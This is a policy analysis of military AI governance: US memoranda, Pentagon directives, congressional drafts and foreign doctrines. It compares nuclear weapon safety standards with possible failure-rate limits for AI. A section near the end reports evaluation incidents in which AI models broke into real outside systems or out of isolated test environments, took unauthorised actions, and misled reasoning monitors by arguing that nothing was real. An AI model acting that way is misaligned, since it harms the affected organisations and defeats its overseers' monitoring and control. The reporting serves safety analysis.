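On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It "rescinds and replaces" NSM-25 "and associated guidance", which on a plain reading includes the framework that lists forbidden uses. The public text does not mention nuclear weapons. A classified annex was due within 90 days and may cover them, but a secret rule cannot reassure a rival or the public.

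The 2026 memorandum is mainly an order to adopt AI faster. It attributes "undue bureaucracy" to earlier administrations and requires agencies to make the most advanced commercial models broadly available to their staff without delay. Its safety content, under the heading of assurance, requires all AI that the agencies adopt to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and defines each term. Robustness, for example, means maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, including ones outside the system's intended conditions. Controllability is the ability to monitor a system and correct it as needed.

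These definitions are sensible, but each describes a quality that a system can have in varying degrees. They do not specify how reliable an AI must be before it may choose a target, or how quickly someone must be able to correct it. The memorandum left that to later documents. Within 120 days, the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies had to submit standard methods for testing and evaluating national security AI. Other officials had 90 days to issue a policy on how agencies govern the AI in their national security systems. If these documents contain measurable thresholds, they could matter more for safety than the memorandum.

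The firmest prohibitions in NSPM-11 concern Americans at home. Agencies may not use AI to censor speech, embed ideological bias or carry out unlawful surveillance. Other clauses are meant to stop commercial suppliers from disabling systems that the forces depend on. NSPM-11 has no comparable list of things that AI must never do on the battlefield. It does make clear who answers for a failure, because commanders and heads of agencies remain accountable for meeting their obligations, but the obligations listed in that passage concern speech, privacy and civil liberties.

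Only section 1638, which is still law, and the previous administration's policy statements remain of the nuclear rule. The current administration is reviewing nuclear strategy out of public view. None of this shows that anyone intends to hand nuclear decisions to software, and senior officers have continued to promise human authority over them, as General Cotton did in 2025. But the only public rule ordering every national security agency to keep a human in the critical steps lasted less than two years, while the surety standards for warheads have kept their substance since 1960. One likely reason is that the surety standards are part of departmental instructions that engineers and crews use every day, while the AI rule was not in force long enough to become routine.

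### The missing revision

The same memorandum gave the secretary of defense 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, so the new version was due by 3 September 2026. As of 8 December 2026, the 2023 text was still the latest public version. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or finished the revision without releasing it. The law on notifying Congress would not by itself make a revision public.

In brief instructions, the president asked for a directive under which the forces adopt AI deliberately and keep it subject to the chain of command. The secretary must also review the directive every year. Annual review suits a technology that changes monthly, and with it the Pentagon would have caught the arrival of language models sooner than it did with ten years between the first two versions. But testers and crews need time to learn a rule and build procedures around it, and a rival has little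 reason to rely on a limit that may disappear at the next review. The surety programme handles this by keeping its four standards fixed and revising the methods for meeting them. The Pentagon could divide an AI directive in the same way.

Over the summer, analysts debated how to define autonomous weapons. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, favours updating the existing definitions rather than starting again. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), goes further and treats the whole AI-enabled "kill chain" as a weapon system, so the software that combines sensor data, picks targets and decides when to strike is a weapon, just as the drone is. *Trump's AI mandate*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, argues that no definition will be enough and that engineers should build human control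 into the systems themselves.

CSIS identifies the real gap, because most of the judgment in a modern strike may come before anyone chooses a bomb. But if every targeting program counted as a weapon, three senior Pentagon officials would have to review each one before development and again before use, and developers release new versions every few weeks. A workable directive would probably need a lighter review for routine updates and a clear rule for which changes require full review. Building in human control raises the same problem of definition, because someone still has to decide which systems need it.

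The politics of the revision have also shifted. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to require suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* describes how the use of AI in large operations in Venezuela and Iran has drawn further attention to a directive few people outside the Pentagon had followed. "Lawful" is a lower standard than "safe" because the law of armed conflict requires commanders to take feasible precautions to spare civilians but does not set a maximum failure rate for software or a minimum number of tests.

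### What Congress has added

Congress has used the annual defence act to fill some of the gaps. The act for fiscal 2026 created an AI Futures Steering Committee. Senior Pentagon officials on the committee will write policy on the evaluation, governance and risks of advanced AI, according to the Institute for Law & AI. The committee's work also covers artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people across most kinds of mental work. The deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs lead the committee, which must report to Congress by the end of January 2027. The act also requires a standard framework for assessing the AI models the Pentagon uses.

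The committee is well placed to write a doctrine because its members can give orders to the whole department. It also considers systems that no one has fielded yet, while they are still easy to forbid. But it is temporary, and its leaders hold two of the offices that already decide which autonomous weapons to approve or exempt. They would be judging the risks of programmes they are also responsible for speeding up.

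The Senate Armed Services Committee proposed much firmer rules for fiscal 2027. On 10 June it approved a draft that borrows heavily from the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), a bill by Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a framework that endorses lethal autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of them, but attaches legal conditions.

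The draft makes the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" more concrete by listing specific requirements. Operators must be able to supervise the system, intervene and shut it down. The system must have fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control, provide enough data for its controllers to monitor it, and record which targets it selected and by what logic. An inspector can check for an off switch or a log more easily than for an "appropriate" level of judgment. After a bad strike, the records would be especially useful for finding out whether the software misread an image or a person ignored its warning. But a log of a learned system's inputs and outputs may not show why it chose a target, so the requirement to record its "logic" could be hard to meet.

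The draft would also turn the directive's reviews into law and give a larger role to the Pentagon's director of operational test and evaluation, whose office judges whether weapons work in realistic conditions. The office would have to establish that AI systems perform as expected against an enemy who adapts. This role is the closest the proposal comes to the independent second opinion in nuclear surety. But Liang reports that the administration's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, which could leave it with too few testers to meet its legal duty.

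Another provision would set up an incident repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The near misses may be the most valuable entries, because serious accidents are rare and militaries can learn much the same from a drone that almost attacked the wrong vehicle as from one that did. The repository would work only if units reported mistakes that nobody else had noticed, and soldiers will do that only if honest reports do not ruin their careers.

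The Senate committee would prohibit the use of autonomy or AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". This is the clearest prohibition in any of the American texts, and it would have the force of law, but it is narrower than the 2022 posture review. AI could help detect an attack, rank the president's options and choose the targets, as long as a human made the final decision. The committee did not include a separate ban on AI in nuclear targeting that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed. There is a case for leaving it out, since planners have used computers for targeting since the Cold War and a ban might cover harmless calculations.

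The House committee's version would require the Pentagon to update its own directive and consider many of the same issues, but would leave more of the detail to the department. The Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that the House version would also go further by extending Directive 3000.09 to mission planning, which Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, another Washington think tank, called a "big change". That would bring at least some decision-support software under the directive for the first time. The most useful act would combine the House's scope with the Senate's specific requirements.

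The full House passed its bill on 22 July. On 8 December 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a 4,110-page text negotiated between the two chambers (Smith, 2026). The nuclear ban and the incident repository were still proposals on that date. The chambers disagreed about how to pass the text, because the Senate wanted to combine it with other legislation, including a bill to keep the government funded. Congress has passed a defence act every year since 1961, so some version is likely to become law, but provisions from one chamber's draft often change or disappear in negotiation.

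### The Autonomous Warfare Command

The United States is also creating an organisation that could write and teach doctrine for autonomous weapons. On 30 September 2026, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). A combatant command directs forces from all the services, either in one region or for one kind of task, as Strategic Command does for nuclear weapons. Senators had proposed a similar command in June, led by a four-star general (Novelly, 2026, *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command*).

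The Pentagon's schedule for its new Autonomous Warfare Command is tight. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a one-page memorandum, dated 30 November, that Vincent obtained. The Pentagon is to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027, and the command is to start operating by 1 October 2027. The command needs authority from Congress, but the officials setting it up wrote that the secretary could delegate existing powers if legislation did not arrive. Their mission statement is about building cheap uncrewed weapons quickly, sustaining them in large numbers and "winning the cost exchange", which means making an enemy spend more than the United States does. It does not mention accidents or human control.

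A command's mission statement does not set its safety rules, and Strategic Command also exists to fight if it has to. A single headquarters could greatly improve safety. Each service now runs its own drone programmes, so a lesson from a Navy accident may never reach the Army. One commander could impose common training and a common way of reporting failures. The Senate's version of the command would be responsible for "doctrine development" as well as for joint training and for helping other commands use the weapons.

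The risk is that the same headquarters would promote the weapons and write the rules for them. The U.S. Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated civilian nuclear power until 1974, when Congress split the agency after years of complaints that promotion came first. The lesson is that the new command can write the procedures, but an office outside its chain of command should decide whether a weapon is safe enough to field. The director of operational test and evaluation could fill that role if the office keeps its staff.

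### Rules in other countries

Britain's main text is Joint Service Publication (JSP) 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which sets rules for the whole Ministry of Defence and the armed forces. The ministry published it in November 2024 to put its 2022 ethical principles into practice. NATO adopted an AI strategy with six principles of responsible use in 2021 and revised it in 2024. France relies on ministers' statements and on a 2021 opinion from its Defence Ethics Committee. China set out its views in papers to the United Nations in 2021 and 2022. In 2022, Russia's defence ministry adopted a concept for weapons that use AI, which Russian diplomats have summarised at the UN. In October 2024, India's armed forces received ETAI, a framework for evaluating trustworthy AI.

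| State or alliance | What it rules out | Who answers for failure | What backs the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Weapons without suitable human involvement | Named senior officers in each defence organisation | Mandatory inside the ministry |
| NATO | No weapon by name | Humans, under each member's own rules | A review board that cannot overrule members |
| France | Fully autonomous lethal weapons | Commanders and political leaders | Ministers' word; the committee only advises |
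| China | Weapons that meet five conditions | Humans; no office named | No published procedure |
| Russia | Nothing beyond existing law | The official who orders the use | No published procedure |
| India | No weapon by name | No office named in the public summary | Guidelines for developers and evaluators |

France and China both reject a category of autonomous weapon, but each defines the category so narrowly that it would include hardly any real weapons. The French committee defined a fully autonomous lethal weapon as one that can change its own rules of operation beyond the limits people have set, and act without any assessment by a human commander. France renounces those weapons but accepts "partially autonomous" ones, which may select and attack targets within limits on time, area and type of target that a commander has set. France would class many of the weapons that the Pentagon calls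 autonomous as partially autonomous.

China's 2022 paper calls for a ban on "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and lists five characteristics of them: they are lethal, operate without human control from start to finish, cannot be stopped once they start, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. On the usual reading, a weapon has to meet all five. Commanders would not want a weapon they could not stop, and existing law already forbids one that kills indiscriminately. China could therefore sign such a ban and continue almost any programme it is likely to have. A generous reading is that the paper sets a minimum on which rivals could agree, though that minimum forbids far less than the paper's language suggests.

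Britain opposes any weapon that would operate without "context-appropriate human involvement" over its lifetime, whatever technology it uses. A rule based on human involvement is harder to evade with a clever definition of the technology, but it also leaves the Ministry of Defence to decide what is appropriate in each context, as the Pentagon does with its own phrase. Britain is clearer about nuclear weapons, promising in its 2022 defence AI strategy to maintain "human political control" of them at all times, whatever use the forces make of AI in strategic systems. India's 2003 nuclear doctrine lets only the civilian political leadership authorise retaliation, which would seem to exclude a machine, although the doctrine was not written with AI in mind.

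Russia sees no need for new prohibitions. Its diplomats argue that the existing law of war is enough and that each state should choose its own form of human control, such as direct control by an operator or limits on a weapon's targets, area and running time. This approach is reasonable as engineering and close to what France accepts, but it commits Russia to almost nothing, because Russia keeps the right to decide which limits to apply and publishes none of them.

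All six insist that people remain responsible, but the responsible person is easier to identify under some than others. Under JSP 936, each major defence organisation must appoint a senior officer for responsible AI, teams must assess the ethical risks of their projects, and the projects with the most serious risks go to top officials or ministers. After a failure, an investigator would know whom to question first. Russia assigns responsibility to the official who sets the weapon its task and gives the order. That is simple, but it holds only that official responsible, who may have had no way of knowing the software was faulty. A rule that also named the people who tested and approved the system would give them a reason to be careful.

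NATO's principles require "clear human responsibility" and the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. In 2022 the alliance set up a Data and AI Review Board to help members apply the principles and to develop a certification standard. But NATO owns few weapons and decides by consensus, so it cannot stop a member from fielding a system that fails the standard. Its influence is more likely to come through purchasing and joint operations. Allies that share targeting data, for example, have a practical reason to ask how a partner's software produced it.

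India's framework has five principles: reliability and robustness, safety and security, transparency, fairness, and privacy. It tells developers and evaluators how to judge a system, so it is more like an engineer's checklist than a list of prohibitions. That could make it more useful in daily work than a diplomatic paper on human control, because an evaluator with test criteria can reject a bad system before it reaches a unit. But India has not said publicly who may overrule the evaluator, and whether a safety test is binding in practice depends on who has that power.

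Public texts are also a poor guide to how strict a force is. China's military surely has internal rules on testing and authority, but they may be tougher or looser than those in its UN papers, and a rival cannot tell which. American texts, which Chinese analysts can read, have long been more useful in this respect. Nineteen days after Trump signed the 2026 memorandum, Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026) explained that the memorandum told the military and intelligence agencies to speed up their adoption of AI and rescinded the Biden memorandum. Washington thus let its main competitor know that an earlier set of limits was gone, without saying publicly what had replaced the nuclear limit.

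The strongest legal duty on most of these states comes from Article 36 of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which requires a government to determine whether a new weapon would break international law before adopting it. Britain, France, China and Russia are all parties. The United States and India are not, but the Pentagon requires a similar legal review, which is the only part of the approval process that Directive 3000.09 does not allow officials to waive. Each government carries out the review itself, usually in secret, and no international body checks the result. The duty applies to weapons and methods of warfare, so states can disagree about whether a program that only proposes targets needs a review.

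## Limits on accidents: can military AI have a numerical safety standard?

No national rule on military AI sets a limit on how often a system may fail. American nuclear weapons have had such limits since 1968. These are too strict for any laboratory to confirm by testing alone, so weapon designers had to meet them in another way. Whether military AI can have a comparable standard depends largely on whether the designers' method works for software whose behaviour is learned.

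### The always/never problem

A nuclear weapon must always detonate when the president orders it and never detonate otherwise. The two demands conflict, because every switch that blocks an accidental explosion is also a part that can break and leave a dud. Weaver, an engineer at Sandia National Laboratories, recounts in *One in a Million, Given the Accident* that the Army resisted an extra safety switch on its missile warheads in the late 1950s for this reason. Sandia is responsible for the safety of the complete weapon. Some officers also took offence. When Sandia's staff called such devices "goofproofers", the Air Force replied that it had no "goof off" personnel, according to the National Security Archive (2022), which publishes declassified documents.

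The Pentagon treats safety and reliability as separate properties. Reliability is the chance that a weapon works as designed in the conditions it was built for. Safety concerns how the weapon fails, including in a crash or a fire, and the Pentagon requires the weapon to be safe "with or without human intervention". Most AI policy instead relies on a person to notice a fault and step in.

Crews kept the nuclear material in the first nuclear weapons separate from the rest of the bomb until shortly before use. A crash could set off the conventional explosive, but without nuclear material to compress, it could not cause a nuclear explosion. In the late 1950s designers moved to sealed warheads with the nuclear material permanently inside. These were quicker to use and could be carried on missiles, but preventing an accidental nuclear explosion now depended entirely on switches and sensors.

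### Goldsboro, Palomares and Thule

On 24 January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up near Goldsboro, North Carolina, dropping two hydrogen bombs of about four megatons each. As one bomb fell by parachute, it went through most of its normal arming sequence because the break-up had pulled the lanyards that start it. Of the bomb's four safety mechanisms, one did not work in the air and the break-up defeated two more, according to the Los Angeles Times' *H-bomb nearly detonated on East Coast in 1961, author writes* (2013). That left only a low-voltage switch, which was in the "safe" position. Parker Jones, a Sandia engineer who reviewed the accident in 1969, pointed out that aircraft had flown with such switches in the wrong position because of shorted wires or human error.

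In January 1966 a B-52 and a refuelling tanker collided over Palomares, Spain. The conventional explosive in two of the four bombs went off on impact and scattered plutonium, and the United States shipped home about 1,400 tons of soil and vegetation. Two years later another B-52 crashed on the sea ice near Thule, Greenland, and fire destroyed all four of its bombs. Neither accident produced a nuclear yield, but both contaminated the territory of an ally. The Air Force had been keeping armed bombers in the air around the clock, so it had to expect some to crash. It ended these flights the day after the Thule crash, a safety measure that required no redesign.

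A less famous accident may have taught the designers more. In December 1964, a bomber crashed on an icy runway in Indiana and burned, exposing five bombs to extreme cold and then intense heat, a combination nobody had designed for. In *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme*, Wolfgang (2012) writes that the accident led designers to seek a general approach to safety instead of preparing weapons for one scenario at a time.

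### The limits of 1968

Officials had proposed numbers before. An early Pentagon study assumed that the public would tolerate accidental nuclear explosions about as often as major earthquakes, and arrived at limits of 1 in 100,000 a year for hydrogen bombs and 1 in 125 a year for atomic bombs. By the late 1960s, some agencies were calculating the risk per weapon and others per stockpile. Carl Walske, the Pentagon's senior official for atomic energy, resolved this difference in a letter of 14 March 1968. A separate letter of 3 April added a limit for cases where the conventional explosive goes off at a single point, as it might when a bullet or fragment hits it.

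| Situation | Highest chance of a nuclear explosion | Counted per |
|---|---|---|
| Normal storage and operation | 1 in 1 billion | Weapon lifetime |
| Abnormal conditions, such as a crash, fire or lightning strike | 1 in 1 million | Accident or exposure |
| Explosive detonates at any one point | 1 in 1 million | Detonation of this kind |

The one-point limit counts any nuclear yield greater than the force of four pounds of TNT. All three figures remain in force.

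The units in the last column mattered as much as the numbers. Stevens (2001) explains in *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* that a typical earlier requirement was "one in a million" with no unit. If that meant per weapon, a stockpile of about 10,000 weapons had a 1 in 100 chance of an accidental nuclear explosion, which no politician could accept. At one in a billion per weapon, the chance for the same stockpile falls to 1 in 100,000.

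The one-point limit closed a loophole. If the explosive was set off at one particular point on its surface, the chance of a nuclear yield was about 1 in 1,000. The chance that an accident would set it off at that point was perhaps another 1 in 1,000, so multiplying the two gave the required one in a million. Stevens thinks this kind of calculation is fundamentally weak, because it tends to ignore how errors in each estimate carry through to the product. The new wording applied to "any one point", so a design had to pass at its worst point, however unlikely a hit there might be. People who test AI face a similar temptation to average its performance over easy and hard cases.

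### Strong links, weak links and unique signals

Sandia set up a safety department at about the same time, and its engineers soon concluded that they could not calculate whether existing weapons met the limits. Too few weapons had been in accidents, and nobody knew how the parts would behave in every possible accident. So the engineers burned and crushed the hardware to find out. Circuit boards melted and shorted, and wires from opposite sides of a warhead touched. The engineers kept the wreckage in a "burned board room" to show visiting officials.

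The new design starts with a metal barrier that keeps stray electricity, including lightning, away from the parts that set off the explosive. A working weapon has to let some electricity in, so the barrier has switches called strong links, which are built to block current even under severe heat, shock and high voltage. A strong link lets current through only after it receives a unique, complex pattern of pulses that nothing in nature or in an aircraft's wiring is likely to reproduce. If it receives the wrong pattern, it locks itself in the safe position. On many older bombs, 28 volts from the aircraft was enough to move the safety switch, and a loose wire could supply that.

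Modern warheads have two strong links. A person must enter the pattern for the first, and the weapon does not store it. The second typically gets its pattern from a device that senses the correct flight path. (Permissive action links, the coded locks that guard against unauthorised people, are a separate system.)

No strong link can survive every fire, so designers add a weak link, a part that the weapon needs in order to detonate and that fails early. For example, it may melt well below the temperature that would damage a strong link, leaving the weapon permanently unable to detonate. Wolfgang compares the pair to an ice cream bar and a steel padlock, because the ice cream melts long before the lock softens.

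Wolfgang also shows how these parts together meet the limits. In a simplified warhead, an ordinary safety switch and two strong links each fail no more than once in 1,000 times. In normal storage all three would have to fail together, and the chance of that is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a billion. In a crash the designers assume that the ordinary switch has failed, which leaves two strong links and a chance of one in a million. In a long fire, safety depends on the weak link instead. Engineers can support the one-in-a-million figure without observing such a rare event, by testing each part to about 1 in 1,000 and showing that nothing is likely to defeat two of them at once.

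The limits did not make the existing stockpile safe. In 1974 Sandia warned that seven types of air-delivered weapon needed changes or retirement, and officials in Washington mostly stalled. By 1990 only half the weapons had the new design. Military software changes much faster than warheads, so a limit on new AI systems would cover the whole force sooner, provided someone had the authority to withdraw old systems.

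### What an AI limit would have to define

An engineer can measure whether a yield exceeded four pounds of TNT. A limit for AI would need an equally definite event. For a drone that hunts enemy radars, failure could mean attacking anything other than a radar, or anything outside the area its commander set. "Unintended harm" would be too vague, because testers would disagree about which trials to count as failures.

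The limit would also need a unit, such as failures per drone used or per year. If a force used a million autonomous drones a year, and each had a one-in-a-million chance of attacking the wrong target, the force should expect about one such attack a year. At a one-in-1,000 chance, it should expect about 1,000.

The hardest part of setting a limit is deciding which stage of use it covers. Walske's two strictest figures apply only until the weapon receives the signal that begins arming (launch, for a missile warhead). Between launch and the final arming signal, the letter allowed a chance of 1 in 10,000. None of the figures covers whether the warhead is heading for the correct target.

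An autonomous weapon also spends most of its life in storage, in transit or on a launcher, and during that time the nuclear method applies almost unchanged. Engineers could put a lock on the firing circuit that opens only on a signal the software cannot generate, so the weapon would stay safe whatever the software did. A battery that runs down at the end of the mission could serve as a weak link.

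Once a commander releases the weapon, the lock is open and the learned software chooses the target. No mechanical part can tell a tank from an ambulance. Limits on range, area and flying time still reduce the damage a mistake can do, but estimating the chance of a mistake within those limits requires testing the software.

Failing safe is also less simple for AI. A warhead fails safe by doing nothing, which is nearly always what its owner wants, but a ship's defensive gun that does nothing lets the incoming missile through. Decision-support software has no firing circuit to lock, and people can die if it fails to flag a school beside a target.

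### Three million trials

If a drone completes n trials without a failure, testers can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e⁻ⁿᵖ when p is small. This chance falls to 5% when n times p is about 3.

The nuclear case shows that a good safety record can prove little. Wolfgang counts 32 American nuclear weapon accidents, none of which produced a nuclear explosion. Even if all 32 had been equally severe tests of the same design, they would show only that the chance of an explosion in an accident was below about 1 in 11.

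Safety engineers in other industries use four safety integrity levels, which set how often a protective system may fail when needed. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and West, 2025) lists them as examples of established thresholds. The rule of three gives the number of failure-free trials needed to demonstrate each level.

| Standard | Highest failure chance | Clean trials for 95% confidence |
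|---|---|---|
| Safety integrity level 1 | 1 in 10 | About 30 |
| Safety integrity level 2 | 1 in 100 | About 300 |
| Safety integrity level 3 | 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 |
| Safety integrity level 4 | 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 |
| Nuclear weapon, per accident | 1 in 1 million | About 3 million |
| Nuclear weapon, per lifetime | 1 in 1 billion | About 3 billion |

Showing with 95% confidence that a system fails no more than once in a million trials takes about three million trials without a failure. A force that ran one live trial every minute, day and night, would need almost six years to complete them, and a single failure would raise the total to about 4.7 million. Wolfgang calls a one-in-a-million rate almost impossible to verify by testing, because it would take tens or hundreds of thousands of parts, far more than the factories ever make. That estimate is too low for 95% confidence,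 which would take about three million parts.

Simulation can add millions of trials, but these count as evidence only if the simulated engagements resemble the battlefield and differ from one another. Three million pictures of the same 50 vehicles are closer to 50 trials than to three million. The count should restart whenever developers change the software in a way that could affect its behaviour. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) adds that the performance of modern AI can degrade after deployment even if nobody changes the system, a problem known as drift.

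A failure rate is a less reliable guide when there is an enemy, because it describes what happens when conditions arise more or less at random. Lightning, one of the hazards a nuclear weapon's strong link guards against, fits that description, but an opposing army will study a drone for weaknesses. If the army finds a paint pattern that makes the software mistake a bus for a missile launcher, a failure that testers saw once in a million trials could happen every time.

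### Checks that fail together

Nobody can test directly for very rare failures, so a military AI standard could copy the nuclear shortcut of combining two weaker checks. Suppose one program identifies a target, a second reviews it, and each is wrong once in 1,000 cases. Both will be wrong together once in a million cases, but only if their mistakes are independent.

Now suppose that a tenth of each program's failures come from a cause that affects both, such as smoke obscuring the camera they share. That cause alone makes both fail in one-tenth of 1/1,000 of cases, or 1 in 10,000. Their independent failures coincide in less than one in a million cases, which adds little to the total. Both programs therefore fail together about 100 times as often as they would if all their failures were independent. A third program using the same camera would hardly help. To reduce the rate to about two in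 a million, designers would have to cut the shared portion of failures from a tenth to a thousandth.

Goldsboro was a failure of this kind, because the aircraft's break-up defeated two safety mechanisms at once. Sandia responded by making the two strong links physically different. In one missile warhead, for example, one link works electrically and the other magnetically (Sandia Lab News, 2013). Nuclear warning systems similarly pair a satellite with a radar. Weaver warns that engineers may multiply probabilities only when the failures are independent, and that independence is harder to establish as a system becomes more complex.

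Two AI models trained on similar data are therefore a weak pair, and so are a model and a reviewer who sees only its output. A force could do better by pairing a camera with radar, or by having a different team build the second program from different data. It would still have to use the design to argue that the two fail independently, because proving through testing that they fail together less than once in a million cases takes the same three million trials.

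### Failures in conditions nobody tested

In 2026 several AI companies found that their models had broken into real computer systems during tests. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, described three such incidents in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published in July, and added a fourth in a longer assessment in September. In all four, testers had given a model a hacking exercise and told it that it was in a simulation with no internet access. But a configuration error had left it connected, and the model entered outside organisations' systems.

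Anthropic first regarded the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept referring to the internet as simulated. After further study it also blamed the models, concluding that they tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real and were willing to risk harm to finish the task. Its tests before release had not warned of misbehaviour this serious, because it had never run a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved inside the permitted area.

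An average rate can be misleading. Anthropic searched about 481 million records of model activity and found no other case as severe. The four incidents involved seven test runs, so the crude rate is about one in 69 million, which looks better than the nuclear limit for accidents. But when Anthropic recreated the main features of the situation, the model behind the worst incident took severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in about 30%. The crude rate was low mostly because models rarely encountered those conditions. However, the models correctly called the recreation a simulation, so they might behave differently when the harm is real.

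These incidents also had shared causes. One outside partner had built all four exercises. Anthropic then tested automated monitors that read a model's reasoning, and found that they would have missed the worst case because the model's argument that nothing was real also misled the monitor. Strong links are not subject to this kind of common-cause failure, because an argument has no effect on a steel switch. Other monitors, which block harmful actions as they happen, caught the behaviour reliably.

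There are reasons not to read too much into this. The models were running without their usual safeguards, they stuck to their assigned task, and Anthropic found no attempt to hide anything. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to attack a computer. But armed forces will tell models to attack things, in places where signs of what is real and what is permitted often conflict.

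Anthropic believes that proper isolation from the internet would have prevented all four incidents, which supports the nuclear approach of putting the barrier outside the component that might misbehave. But the barrier has to be strong. Also in July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Isolation also cannot help when the job requires internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate incident, reported by the UK AI Security Institute in August, in which testers had deliberately given a Claude model internet access and it still took actions nobody had authorised.

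### How safe is safe enough?

Khlaaf and West argue that governments are accepting AI for national security at levels of risk they would reject in other dangerous technology. Traditionally, public institutions first decide how much risk to accept, and engineers then show that a system stays within that limit in a defined use. They take this division of work from Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis. Starr thought that experts in a democracy should measure risks and let others decide whether to accept them. Khlaaf and West write that AI developers both decide how much risk to accept and show that their systems stay within it.

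They also object to the evidence that developers offer. General benchmarks test a model on a broad range of tasks, whereas aviation regulators certify a particular design against particular requirements. Their main military example is Israel's use of AI in Gaza. Israeli forces used AI models to transcribe and translate intercepted calls, although such models were known to be weak in Arabic. They also estimated the number of civilians in an area from mobile phone data, which missed children without phones. Errors like these compound when each program relies on the output of the one before. If three programs in a row are each right 95% of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right only 86% of the time.

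The argument does not depend on how capable the latest models are, since even a very good model needs a threshold to meet. Its weak point is that Khlaaf and West give no measured failure rate for any system in service, so they cannot show how far any of these systems falls below an established threshold. Armed forces keep such figures secret, if they have them.

The Pentagon replies that delay is dangerous too. In the Department of War's January AI strategy (2026), Hegseth told commanders that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", as quoted in Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine*. "Alignment" means how well a system's behaviour matches what people intend. Hegseth has also listed testing and evaluation among the barriers that the department now treats as operational risks, according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers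 to Efficient AI Development*. Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* criticizes this approach for measuring success by how fast the forces adopt AI rather than by whether it works. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees more caution in two presidential directives from June, including the memorandum that rescinded NSM-25.

Delay can lead to deaths. If analysts misidentify 1 target in 100, and new software would reduce that to 1 in 500, a force that identifies 1,000 targets a month would make ten mistakes a month without the software and two with it. Holding the software back for a year to prove a rate of 1 in 10,000 would mean 96 extra mistakes. But this calculation is reliable only if the figure of 1 in 500 is accurate, and that figure has to come from the realistic testing that Hegseth counts as a barrier.

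Khlaaf and West reject human performance as a yardstick because AI fails in different and less predictable ways. That goes too far for tasks people already do, where the alternative to the software is a tired analyst rather than perfect safety. But they are right that matching the average human is not enough, because a flaw in a model can produce the same mistake in every unit on the same day, while an analyst's mistake usually affects only that analyst's work.

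The case from military advantage is harder to judge because it depends on what other weapons a force has. The United States could stop keeping bombers in the air in 1968 partly because missiles on land and in submarines had taken over the most urgent targets. A navy facing a swarm of drones may have no such substitute, and could reasonably accept a less proven gun. That is a reason for someone other than the programme's manager to set a different threshold for emergencies in advance, but not a reason to have no threshold.

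A realistic standard would therefore have two parts. Before release, a force could require no more than one failure in a million and use physical locks to achieve it. After release, it could set a looser limit for each narrow use, such as one wrong target in 1,000 for the drone that hunts radars, and require about 3,000 varied trials without an error before each major version enters service. Officials could then use the incident repository that senators have proposed to check whether the weapon stayed within the limit in the field. At 10,000 attacks a year, the standard would still permit about ten on the wrong target, and officials would have to be willing to defend that number.

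## Command authority: who may give the order and what enforces it

A drone that never hits the wrong target is still dangerous if a hacker or a rebellious officer can tell it what to attack. Nuclear states dealt with this danger first by deciding who may order an attack, and later by building weapons that would not work for anyone else.

### One person decides

American forces planned to drop a third atomic bomb on Japan on 19 August 1945. In *A Sobering Duty*, Kos and Gibbons (2025) recount that when President Truman heard of the plan, he told military leaders not to use another bomb without his explicit approval. The National Security Council made this standing policy in 1948, leaving the decision to the president "when he considers such decision to be required". The Pentagon reaffirmed the rule, known as sole authority, in 2024.

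Its legal basis is less settled than its wording. The Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons* traces it largely to policy tradition, while the Congressional Research Service, which briefs lawmakers, derives it from the president's constitutional role as commander in chief. Congress could replace a tradition with an ordinary law, but if the power is constitutional, a president could challenge that law in court as an intrusion on it.

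By the early 1960s the United States had sent nuclear weapons to NATO countries for its own forces and for allied ones, and a policy made in Washington could not physically stop someone at a European airfield from using one without authorization. According to the National Security Archive, officials worried that an ally might seize a weapon or that a disturbed individual might try to fire one.

### Locks, codes and pairs

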